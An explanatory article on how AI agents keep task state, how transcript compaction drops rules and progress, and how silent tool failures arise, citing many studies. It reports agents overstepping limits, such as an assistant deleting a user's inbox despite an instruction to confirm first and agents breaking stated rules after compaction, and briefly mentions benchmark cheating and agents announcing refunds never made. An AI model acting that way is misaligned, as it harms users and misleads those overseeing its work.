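# Explicit State and Structured Handoffs in AI Agents That Use Many Tools

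## What is an agent's state, and where is it kept?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model requests an action, such as a database search or a payment, receives the result, and requests another, until it stops. Companies use agents to write software and deal with customers, and one task can take hundreds of requests. The agent's *state* is everything about a task in progress that determines what should happen next, including which steps are finished, which are waiting on someone, and what the agent may not do. A program can keep the state in named fields, the way an accounting system keeps a balance. Agents commonly keep a growing text record instead, and the model infers the state again each time it reads that text.

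### The agent loop

An agent has two parts, the language model and an ordinary program around it, which engineers call the *harness*. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines this sort of agent as the sum of the two. The harness builds the model's input, runs its requests and stores records. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a university teaching page from FAU, states that "the model never runs anything." The model can only write a *tool call*, a request with named arguments, which the harness carries out on an outside system.

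For example, an agent that handles returns for an online shop might have four tools: one each to look up orders, check stock, issue refunds and send email. A customer writes that the coat in her order is too small. The harness builds the first input from the shop's instructions, descriptions of the tools and the customer's message. The model can respond with a message for the customer or a tool call. Here, it calls the order lookup with the order number. The harness runs the lookup, adds the call and its result to the *transcript*, the running list of instructions, model outputs and tool results, and sends the whole transcript back to the model, which may then call the stock check. This repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call.

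*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each input normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so that the server can reuse the computation it has already done on that part. The total text Codex sends therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. The transcript must also fit within the *context window*, the most text a model can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Before the transcript reaches this limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, a step called compaction.

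The harness resends all this because the model retains nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues write the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. A call changes none of the model's parameters and leaves no variable behind, so the next prompt has to contain whatever the next call needs. If the harness dropped the order lookup from the returns agent's transcript, the model would have no record of it. The harness can also add messages the model never wrote. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide to calling its Claude models, says that developers by default send the full history with each request and may write Claude's earlier messages themselves.

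Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers. OpenAI offers conversation objects that persist across sessions, and Anthropic has a beta feature that keeps a thread going for five minutes after its last request. The model still has no memory of its own, so OpenAI charges for every earlier input token in the chain even when a developer passes only the identifier of the previous response.

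### Four kinds of state

If the model holds no state between calls, something else must. In the returns case, suppose the order has two items, a coat at $240 and boots at $95. The agent has found that the larger coat is out of stock, the customer has asked for a refund on the coat, and the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200. The state to track then falls into four kinds: progress (done, pending, failed), facts about the outside world, constraints and permissions, and the reasons for past choices. Each kind can be stored in several places.

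| | Transcript | File or database | Tool server | Someone's head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress** | the call that emailed the manager | a task row with the status "awaiting approval" | the payment system's list of refunds | the manager has decided and not yet replied |
| **Facts** | the order as it stood at lookup | a saved copy of the order | the live stock count | the customer has already posted the coat back |
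| **Constraints** | one sentence about $200 in the instructions | a policy file with the limit | a refund tool that rejects $240 without an approval code | the manager never approves refunds on sale items |
| **Reasons** | the empty stock result, then the offer of a refund | a note: "larger size out of stock" | a comment field on the refund, if there is one | why the manager made an exception last week |

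Other papers classify state differently. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a memory system for agents, uses five types: the user's requirements, tool observations, attributes of particular things, the agent's judgements, and artifacts it has produced. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, also counts credentials, shared memory and the triggers that make an agent act unprompted. Four kinds are enough for following a single task, and they differ in who has final authority over them.

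Evidence that a step ran should determine whether an agent's state records it as done. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) give every step of a project one of four statuses (TODO, BLOCKED, DONE, CANCELLED) and let a step become DONE only on a receipt from its execution, not on the model's claim to have finished. Codex is less strict. Its model updates its own plan through a tool call, so the plan is stored in the transcript as the call's arguments and is only as accurate as the model made it.

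Facts about the world change without the agent doing anything. The stock count in the transcript was correct when it arrived, but the shop may have had a delivery since. The live count is on the stock server, and every other count is a copy, which may or may not be dated.

Where state is kept matters most for constraints. The model can overlook a refund limit written in the transcript, but not one that the refund tool enforces by rejecting the call. Codex uses both kinds of limit. According to Bolin, the harness opens the conversation with a message that describes which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user for permission. That message covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits. If the user changes the permissions partway through, the harness adds a new message at the end and leaves the old one in place, because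 editing it would disrupt the reuse of earlier computation. The transcript then contains two sets of permissions, and a reader has to know that the later one applies. Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of state. Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the 435 works they examined dealt with what authorises a piece of state to influence an action.

When circumstances change, an agent needs to know the reasons for its earlier decisions and the terms attached to them. Li and colleagues give the example of a traveller who books hotel A for $200 and plans to reconsider if hotel B gets cheaper. B then drops to $160. An agent that remembers only "booked A, prefers cheaper" will switch to B. This is a mistake because A charges an $80 cancellation fee, which brings the total to $240.

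A company may also be unable to read an agent's reasons in its own transcripts. In Codex, the model's reasoning comes back as a short readable summary and an encrypted block. The harness sends the block back with the next request, and only OpenAI's server can decrypt it. The reasons are therefore stored and available to the next call, but an engineer who opens the transcript can read only what the agent did and, at best, a summary of why.

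### The same moment, written twice

It is now 10:15, and the returns agent has just asked the manager for approval. Its transcript holds these items:

1. The shop's instructions, two pages on tone, greetings and return windows, with one sentence in the middle about refunds above $200.
2. The customer's message: the coat from order 5512 is too small, could she have the next size up, and the boots are lovely.
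3. A call to the order lookup, and a result with some forty fields, among them the two items and their prices.
4. A call to the stock check for the larger coat, and a result with the quantity 0.
5. A message in which the agent apologises and offers a refund.
6. The customer's answer, which is that it should just refund it then.
7. A call that emails the manager about order 5512, and a result confirming that the mail server took the message.

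The same moment as a record with named fields:

```
order:           5512
item_to_refund:  coat
amount:          $240
done:            order lookup 10:08; stock check 10:09;
                 approval request 10:14
failed:          none
pending:         refund; confirmation email to customer
blocker:         refund above $200 needs manager's approval;
                 not received
fact:            larger coat, 0 in stock at 10:09
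reason:          customer wanted an exchange; larger size out
                 of stock; she accepted a refund at 10:12
```

Somebody who has only the transcript must infer the following:

- "It" in the customer's answer means the coat, so the sum is $240 and not the $335 for the whole order.
- $240 is above the limit in the instructions, so the rule applies to this refund.
- The email to the manager was the request for approval that the rule demands.
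- No approval has come and no refund has gone out. No item in the transcript states either of these. The reader has to get to the end and notice that both events are missing.
- The agent dropped the exchange because of the stock result, and didn't simply forget that she had asked for one.

None of these inferences is hard, but the model has to repeat them at every call, and the ones about missing events hold only if the transcript is complete. If the harness has trimmed old items to save space, the model can't conclude that no refund was issued just because the transcript doesn't show one.

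Mistakes can also persist in the record, because a person or program drew the inferences once and wrote down only the results. If the writer took "it" to mean the whole order, every later reader will work from a refund of $335, and nothing in the record will show that the figure came from an ambiguous sentence.

State that a reader must infer in this way is *implicit*, and state that a person or a program can read off from named fields is *explicit*. Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, draw much the same contrast, between state that an agent tracks informally across free text and a written model of the entities, variables, actions and constraints in a problem. (They also claim that the written model leads to fewer broken constraints. For this they offer ratings such as "Low" and "Medium" that they themselves gave to selected examples, so the vocabulary is more useful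 than the result.)

State can be more or less explicit. A transcript in which the model has written "still waiting for the manager" is a little more explicit than one without that remark. A checklist is more explicit than either, and a status field that can take only four values is more explicit still. Explicitness also varies within the record above. A program can test whether `amount` exceeds 200, but it can do little with `reason` except pass it on. Saving state to disk doesn't make it any more explicit if nobody can decrypt the file.

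How explicit a record is does not reliably predict how the model will use it. Zhang and colleagues simulated a procurement project in which one step was already finished, and had the user mention that step again without asking for it to be repeated. Their agent, built on the open model Qwen3-235B with step-by-step reasoning off, was given an accurate checklist with the step marked DONE. It replied that the checklist already listed the step as done, then booked it a second time.

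There is also the question of how much of a transcript is state at all. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, put it formally. The full history at step t is

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where each o is an observation and each a an action. The history is sufficient by construction, since it leaves nothing out, and the model has to dig the useful part out of it every time. Their alternative is a small state that a program updates at each step from the old state, the last action and the new observation:

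s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1}).

In the returns case, φ would take the order lookup, keep the two items and their prices, and discard the other fields. The state is good enough if the same agent succeeds about as often with s_t as with c_t. Chittepu and colleagues searched for such programs in two simulated text worlds, one of household chores and one of school science experiments. At best, the programs cut the model's average input by 71% in the first and 57% in the second. Success rates were 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +5.3.

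So in those worlds most of the transcript was not state. What belongs in the state depends on which questions can still come up, so the result probably applies only partly to an agent like the one at the shop. A simulated chore is over when it succeeds, but a customer can come back in a week, and a manager can ask why the agent offered a refund. The hotel case depends on the kind of detail that φ would have learned to discard if nothing during the search had depended on it.

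### State, event log, checkpoint and trace

*State*, *event log*, *checkpoint* and *trace* mean different things, though people use them almost interchangeably. In the returns example, the state at 10:15 is that the refund is blocked until the manager approves it. An event log is an append-only list of what happened: order looked up at 10:08, stock checked at 10:09, approval requested at 10:14. The log doesn't record that the refund is blocked, but a program that knows the $200 rule can work that out from the events. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state at one moment, from which a run can resume. A checkpoint from 10:12 would still be valid, but it would be out of date by 10:15 because it predates the email to the manager. A trace is the record of a run that people or programs inspect afterwards. It may include timings, token counts and the model's version, none of which affect what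 should happen next, and it may lack a value that a restart would need.

The transcript resembles an event log, and a harness that never edits it can use it as one. Once the harness trims or summarises it, the transcript is no longer a complete log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of its hosted agent service, argues for keeping the two separate. The service stores each session as an append-only log outside both the harness and the model's context window. The harness can fetch any part of the log and rework it before passing it to the model. If the harness crashes, a new one loads the log and continues from the last event. The log can also serve as a trace, since it holds every model call, tool call and result. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, a whole run can be reconstructed from it.

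A stream of events is not a usable trace by itself, as an earlier version of the service shows. That version kept the session, the harness and the workspace in a single container. When a session got stuck, engineers could see only a live feed of events from outside, in which a harness bug, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container. Because the container often also held the user's data, Anthropic writes, the team effectively could not debug it.

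## Can a model keep track of a task from its transcript alone?

A strong model can keep track of a long task from its transcript, though not reliably, if the transcript is complete and the harness sends all of it back. In many long-running agents, the transcript eventually gets too long and the harness replaces it with a summary, so the agent has to work from what the summary contains. The agent can often still keep track of its progress, particularly when its work is in files it can reopen, but it is more likely to lose instructions about how to work or what to leave alone.

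### With the whole transcript

Older models lost track after one or two changes. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested this by describing three people standing in a line, listing up to ten swaps of position, and asking whether one person was now to the left or right of another. GPT-3.5 was right 95% of the time before any swap but 54% after one, where guessing would score about 50%. Mixtral, an open model of the same generation, fell to chance after two swaps. GPT-4o scored at least 96% at every number of swaps from one to ten, so the failures of GPT-3.5's generation are no guide to how current agents perform.

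Another of their findings, which has held up better, is that after ten swaps Llama 3 70B was right 52% of the time when it answered immediately and 84% of the time when it wrote out its steps first. Writing out the steps put the intermediate positions in text that the model could read back.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, set a much harder test. They had a model compute MD5, a standard algorithm from 1992 that turns a message into a 32-character code called a digest. MD5 keeps four numbers of 32 bits each, a, b, c and d, and changes them in 64 rounds. Round i computes

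b ← b + ((a + f + K[i] + M[g]) <<< s[i]),

where f is a function of b, c and d, K[i] and s[i] are constants for that round, M[g] is one of the sixteen words of the message, and <<< rotates the bits to the left. Additions wrap around at 2^32. The four numbers then change places: a takes the old d, d the old c, c the old b, and b the new value.

Tools did the arithmetic. The model had to make 196 calls in the right order (two to set up, three in each of 64 rounds and two to finish) and carry the four numbers from each call to the next. The task needs no interpretation, and one wrong bit makes the digest wrong. Pai and Xian could also compare every call with a correct run and see exactly where the model made a mistake. They avoided famous inputs because the model might have memorised their digests.

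If each call succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, a run of n calls succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% reliability per call, a run of 196 calls would therefore succeed only about 14% of the time. The model tested was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that uses about 5.5 billion of its parameters for each token. On servers run by Fireworks, a hosting company, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. Taken at face value, that rate implies about 99.75% reliability per call under the same independence assumption.

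The 62% is probably too high, though, because it leaves out another 71 runs on the same servers that never produced a digest. Those runs looped, stopped early, or were development runs that the researchers aborted, and nearly half of them halted within the first 24 calls. Counting all 105 runs gives 20%, which is too low, since not all of them were proper attempts. On a second host, the same model produced two digests, both wrong, and another 71 runs produced none. Pai and Xian describe their counts as provisional. The experiment shows that a fairly small model can carry exact state through 196 dependent calls, but it doesn't establish how often the model succeeds.

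Success also depended on whether the harness returned the model's reasoning to it. The model writes its reasoning in a separate channel from its messages, and the successful runs fed that reasoning back at every turn. When the harness strips it out, success "collapses", according to Pai and Xian, who give no rate for this condition. Moving the same text into the model's visible messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls, presumably because the model had never seen its reasoning there during training. Some hosts reject any request that contains the reasoning field, so the same model can pass or fail depending on who serves it. An engineer could read a transcript with every call and result in order and not notice that the reasoning the model needed was missing.

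The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong places after a round. A stranger error appeared in seven of the long runs, which skipped rounds 40 to 47 and all ended with the wrong digest. A couple of runs also skipped rounds 24 to 31. Both gaps are the second half of one of the algorithm's four 16-round stages, as if the model had treated the stage as finished. The transcript held every call up to round 39, so no information was missing, but the model had to notice that eight rounds were absent. The returns agent needs the same kind of inference to see that no refund has gone out. A round counter in the harness would have caught the gap immediately.

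Pai and Xian also ran a version in which a second copy of the model did the arithmetic, with a majority vote over three attempts. Those runs failed overwhelmingly because the first copy had carried a number forward incorrectly, and correcting all the arithmetic didn't fix them. The difficulty was keeping track of the state, even though it was only four numbers and a round index.

The worry about long chains comes from earlier controlled work by Sinha and colleagues (2025). As Pai and Xian summarise it, high accuracy on single steps overstates how well a model does over many steps, and models get worse as their own mistakes pile up in the text they read. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning delay this breakdown but don't prevent it.

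Even so, the case for leaving state in the transcript is strong. The transcript loses nothing, so nobody has to decide in advance which details will matter. A model that misreads a sentence on one call can reread it on the next. Context windows have grown to a million tokens, which is enough for a lot of work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on research and programming tasks with time limits of six to ten hours. When they let the transcript reach 380,000 tokens before summarising it, three of their models averaged only 0.7 to 2.0 summaries per run. They judged that with higher limits, summaries would rarely have been triggered.

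Keeping the whole transcript costs money because the harness resends it at every call. Models also tend to get worse as their input grows, even when everything relevant is still in it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites measured drops of 14% to 85%, and reports that Anthropic recommends summarising at as little as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads. A harness may therefore discard a transcript long before it has to.

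### What compaction does

Compaction works in much the same way in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other popular agents. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, went through their designs, and the usual sequence is this:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the transcript and compares the total with a threshold somewhat below the context window.
2. When the total crosses the threshold, the harness pauses the task and sends the model the whole history with a fixed request for a summary.
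3. The summary takes the place of the history. The model's next input consists of the standing instructions, the summary and usually a prompt to carry on.
4. New calls and results accumulate after the summary. The next compaction then summarises the old summary along with everything since.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, can blank out the results of old tool calls before compaction, and some systems keep only the most recent messages. Codex warns users that several compactions in one thread can make the model less accurate.

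The full history normally stays in storage, so the harness could in principle write a new summary from it for every question. Tirmazi and colleagues calculated that with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. The agent would have to do this each time the user asked something. Harnesses carry the summary forward instead. Once a detail has dropped out of it, later summaries can't include that detail unless the agent comes across it again.

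### Why a summary must lose something

A summary has a limited length, and the harness must finish it before anyone knows what the agent will need next. The summary is therefore guaranteed to lack information needed to answer some later question, as a small example shows.

Suppose the returns agent has dealt with four orders, each either refunded or not, so there are 16 possible histories. If the summary has room for only three yes-or-no marks, it can take only eight forms, so at least two histories must lead to the same summary, whatever the marks stand for. Those two histories differ on at least one order. If the manager asks about that order, the agent has the same text to work from in both cases, but the right answers differ.

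Tirmazi and colleagues generalize the argument by treating compaction as one-way communication, a standard problem in computer science. Alice knows the history and sends Bob a single message of at most B bits. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. The shortest summary from which a model can answer a given set of questions, at a given error rate, is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob do the same. The proof is brief because both problems consist of the same two functions, one from a history to a message and one from a message and a question to an answer. Known lower bounds on the length of such messages therefore also apply to summaries.

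Their example is an agent that scans a software project and notes which outside packages it uses. Someone later asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with known security holes. That list could consist of any single package, so the summary must contain enough information to tell whether the project uses any given package. If each package name is a string of m bits and the project uses N packages, this takes at least N(m − log₂ N) bits. For 100 packages out of about a million (m = 20), the bound is 1,336 bits. Writing out the 100 names takes 2,000 bits, so a summary could save at most a third.

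The bound applies when the later question could be any of a very large number of questions. The rule that refunds above $200 need approval takes one line, and every realistic summary has room for it. So the theory explains why a summary must leave something out, but not why it would drop a short rule and keep a long account of the stock check.

Real summaries also seem to be far from the theoretical limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a simple data structure that gives approximate answers to such questions, did substantially better at the same size.

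### Lost progress

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent can finish a task after a compaction. They selected 200 tasks that a fixed agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches, 96 coding tasks and 25 office tasks. They cut each run at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length and had one of twelve models compress the history before the cut to about a tenth of its size. The fixed agent then resumed from the summary, with at most as many actions as the original run had taken after the cut.

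On average the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote the most useful summaries, and with those the agent finished 68.5%.

These numbers probably overstate the damage compaction does in ordinary use. Cutting a history to a tenth of its length is severe, and the coding histories were already short, averaging 5,500 tokens at the latest cut. Some of the failures must also come from the limit on actions, because even an agent with its full history could make one mistake and run out of actions. However, the harness kept the original task instruction word for word, so the test doesn't cover cases where compaction loses part of it.

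The table shows the most informative result, which compares success rates (in percent) by where the progress was kept. Rows with a summary are averages over the twelve models that wrote the summaries.

| | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web search, with summary** | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| **Coding, with summary** | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| **Coding, partly finished files, no summary** | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
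| **Coding, original files, no summary** | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |

A later cut makes web search harder and coding easier. In a search, the evidence exists only in the transcript, so a later cut means the summary has to include more of it. In coding, the agent's edits are already in the files. At the latest cut, an agent given the partly finished files but no account of what had happened solved 71.9% of the tasks, compared with 15.6% when it had to start again with the few actions that remained. At the earliest cut, the summary added nothing to what the files provided.

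Slipstream found that omissions made up roughly 90% of compaction failures in the runs it examined. In one case, an agent looking for a first name that fitted several clues had partly verified "Tom", the right answer. The summary listed only the other two candidates, so the agent checked those and never returned to Tom. The remaining failures involve text that the history doesn't support. One agent had removed a function from one file and was supposed to leave it alone in another, but the summary turned this into an instruction to remove it everywhere. The agent did so and broke the program. Neither summary caused an error message, and each agent's next steps made sense given what it had read.

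Ordinary benchmarks show much less harm from compaction than CompAct-Bench does. Salle and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the low end, the two GPT models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when they reproduced research papers and rebuilt programs. Only GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, did clearly worse when the threshold was low. It scored 0.38 on the paper tasks at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

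The two studies are more compatible than they seem. In Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, the goal never changes, no user interrupts, and the work accumulates on disk. An agent that loses its place can open its files, and it has hours to repeat a step. Salle and colleagues call the usual benchmarks "compaction-friendly" for this reason, and we can learn little from scores on them about anything an agent can't recover from its files. CompAct-Bench removed the spare actions that an agent could use to recover its place.

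### Lost rules

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted on X that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had started rapidly deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. She said the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost. This is her own diagnosis of one incident, and an agent can ignore an instruction for other reasons.

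Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tried to reproduce it. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b an inbox and tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Compaction happened at 100,000 tokens. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise anything. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

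The instruction had survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Deletions occurred in 30 sessions: 28 of the 75 that had lost the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 that had kept it (8%). When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, deletions still occurred in 13 sessions. One of the summaries had recast the task as deleting promotional mail and spam, and a description like that works against a reminder.

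The experiment supports Yue's explanation but doesn't isolate it, because the prompt to continue also came only after compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by giving the agent the same forbidden request with and without compaction. Each test session opens with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continues with routine work, and ends with a request that would break the rule. A program checks the final tool call, so counting violations requires no judgement. Seven models each ran nine such tasks three times.

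No model broke the rule in any of the 189 sessions where the full transcript contained it, which is some of the best evidence for relying on a complete transcript. After compaction, the agents broke the rule in 30% of sessions. Agents that had never been given a rule did the forbidden thing in 47% of sessions, so compaction removed most of the rule's effect.

Results varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of sessions, Gemini-3.5-flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none. When Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, the violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which one acted. After a summary by GLM-5.1, the violation rate for company rules stayed between 7% and 13% for all three acting models. After a summary by DeepSeek, it ranged from 33% to 93%, and was 53% when GLM-5.1 acted.

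The effect also depended on the kind of rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to a company, such as a spending limit, and by 6 for things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. The increase is largest where the transcript is the only source of the rule. Chen deliberately used short summaries, though, and longer ones led to fewer violations, with the rate falling from 28% at a 15-word limit to 7% at a 300-word limit.

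Estimates of how often summaries drop a rule in real work vary widely. Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints from GitHub issues, which are requests for changes to software, along with transcripts of agents that had worked on those issues. None of the summarisers they tried kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Salle and colleagues studied 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, in which the users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them, or closer to 75% when a different model judged the summaries.

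The two studies define constraints differently, which explains some of the gap. More than a third of Salle and colleagues' constraints describe what to build, and summaries nearly always keep those. Wang and colleagues count only *side constraints*, which limit how the agent may do the task and could be removed without changing its goal. But this can't explain all of the gap, because even the worst-kept of the larger categories in the Claude Code sessions survived more than 60% of the time. The summarisers probably explain the rest. Wang and colleagues mostly tested open models and simple methods such as keeping the last five turns, and Chen's results show how much the choice of summariser matters. For an agent built on a leading commercial model, the 81% is likely the better estimate.

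The breakdown by category matters more than the total. In the Claude Code sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness with different material. Of their five types of side constraint, those about how the agent should reach its answer fared worst with every summariser.

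Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, agents rebuild an existing program under three rules: they may not copy the original, use the internet, or submit a solution that merely wraps the original. On average, the first summary had lost 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped nearly all three. The benchmark's score doesn't reflect these omissions, because an agent can do well on the tests with or without the rules in its summary. Salle and colleagues did not find that the loss led to cheating; in their runs, the cheating began before the first compaction.

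They suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without the rules, but not correctly. A rule's distance from the summary request also seems to matter. In Wang and colleagues' tests, most of the model-written summaries were more likely to keep a constraint if it came late in the transcript, close to the request. With transcripts of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in one of their settings. Users tend to state their rules at the start, and harnesses tend to compact when the transcript is long, so the rules are often far from the summary request, where they seem most likely to be lost.

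### Repairs

Asking the summariser to keep the rules doesn't work well. OpenCode's request already included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but the models dropped them anyway. Wang and colleagues wrote a request specifically for side constraints, which helped, but the models still kept fewer than 40% of them in long chat conversations.

Saving the full history to disk doesn't help much either. Salle and colleagues had the harness write everything to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. On the paper tasks, the two models with large context windows scored about the same as before, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent usually has no reason to suspect that it has lost a rule, so it has no reason to search the file for it.

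Keeping side constraints in a list separate from the summary works best. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copy any side constraint into such a list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list held 90% to 95% of the constraints, while the summaries alone had kept 1% to 12%. They also had a model choose between two actions, one of which respected the constraint. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, close to chance, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list.

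In Chen's even simpler version, the harness puts the original rule back in after each compaction, which adds about 47 tokens. Violations in the main test fell from 30% to zero. In a related experiment, Chen took a summary without the rule, on which GLM-5.1 had broken it 60% of the time, and added only the rule. The violations stopped, so in these tests they were caused by the missing rule rather than the length of the history.

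Harnesses already protect the standing instructions in this way, carrying them over unchanged. When Chen put the rule there, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction increased violations by 50 points when the rule came from the user in conversation, 45 when it came from a stored memory, and 33 when it came from a tool result. At the online shop, the $200 limit is fairly safe because it is in the standing instructions. If the manager adds during the conversation that sale items are never refundable, the agent is more likely to break that rule after compaction.

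A list of rules also has problems. A person or model has to recognise each rule when it arrives, and a rule that the extractor misses is no better protected than it would be without the list. Users also change their minds, and Wang and colleagues' extractor adds each new constraint to the end of the list. If the customer first says not to refund the coat and later says to go ahead, a reader needs to know which entry applies. Codex has the same difficulty with its two sets of permissions.

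Slipstream is designed to keep an agent from losing progress when its transcript is summarized. Usually, the agent waits for the summary and then continues from it, so its later behaviour can't show what the summary left out. With Slipstream, the agent keeps working from the full transcript while another model call writes the summary. A judge model then compares the summary with the steps the agent has taken in the meantime. If those steps relied on a fact missing from the summary, the system corrects the summary before using it. With two fairly small open models, this raised accuracy on coding and web search by up to 8.8 percentage points. It also cut total running time by up to 39.7%, because the agent no longer had to wait.

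The check covers only what the agent needs soon. A summary took about as long to write as two steps of web search or four of coding. Most of the errors that Slipstream traced appeared that quickly, with 97% appearing at the first step in web search and 88% within three steps in coding. But an agent sorting emails may take its next three steps without showing that it relies on a rule against deleting them. If the summary has dropped that rule, nothing in those steps would reveal the omission to the judge.

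A model can also break a rule that it has received, as the deletions after a repeated instruction show. A delete tool that required the user's confirmation would have stopped all of those deletions.

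## How does an agent know that a tool call did what was asked?

An agent can usually judge a tool call only by the result the tool returns. If the result contains an error message, models detect the failure about nine times in ten. If the call failed but the result looks normal, they often continue as if it had succeeded. Prompting them to be careful helps mainly when the failure is visible in the result. Programs in the harness that test results or inspect the outside system directly are more reliable.

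A *handoff* is when one agent, tool or person passes work to another, and in most tasks the first handoff is a tool result. When the returns agent records that the larger coat is out of stock, that record is only as reliable as the stock server's response at 10:09.

### Four kinds of bad result

Suppose the manager has approved the refund and the agent is finishing the case. Its calls could go wrong in these ways:

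| | What happens | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared error** | the payment service is down when the agent requests the refund | status "error", service unavailable |
| **Empty result** | the order lookup searches only last year's archive and misses order 5512 | status "ok", no records |
| **Well-formed wrong value** | the stock server ignores the size in the request and counts the coat in every size | status "ok", quantity 14 |
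| **Success with no change** | the refund tool accepts the request, and a later step drops it | status "ok", refund submitted |

A declared error is the easiest to handle, but repeating the call isn't always safe, because a timeout can arrive after the money has gone out. An empty result is ambiguous because it is often correct (some customers have no orders). The wrong stock count would lead the agent to promise a coat that the shop doesn't have, and the dropped refund would lead it to tell the customer that her money is on its way when it isn't. An agent can also make that last mistake when no tool has failed, by announcing a refund that it never requested.

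A *silent failure* is a failure that produces no error signal, so the run appears to have succeeded. The wrong count, the dropped refund, and the empty result when an order existed are all silent failures.

### Where silent failures come from

Many silent failures start in the API, the interface through which a program queries an outside service. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search, with a success code and no warning. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. Three APIs silently dropped a filter whose value had a typo. The researchers could check 14 of the APIs for missing records, and six returned fewer than requested,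 again with no error.

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for similar losses in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific databases adapted for use by agents. The agent reaches each database through an API and a *wrapper*, a small program that translates the agent's calls. For example, an API might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then describes them as if they were the full set.

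Singh and colleagues had a model compare each database's documentation, website, API and wrapper. The model turned any mismatch into a test query and ran it through an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The researchers then checked 198 test cases from 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, most often because data or fields were missing. For example, one API returned an empty organism field for a biological model, although the database's website lists the organism.

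The tests targeted suspected weak points, so 91 out of 198 isn't an estimate of how often ordinary calls fail. The location of the failures is more informative. In most cases, the information was lost before the response reached the agent, so a more capable model reading the same response would not have had it either.

### How often agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how agents react when one tool call goes wrong partway through a task. The study tested six models, none of them a current flagship, on 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3.

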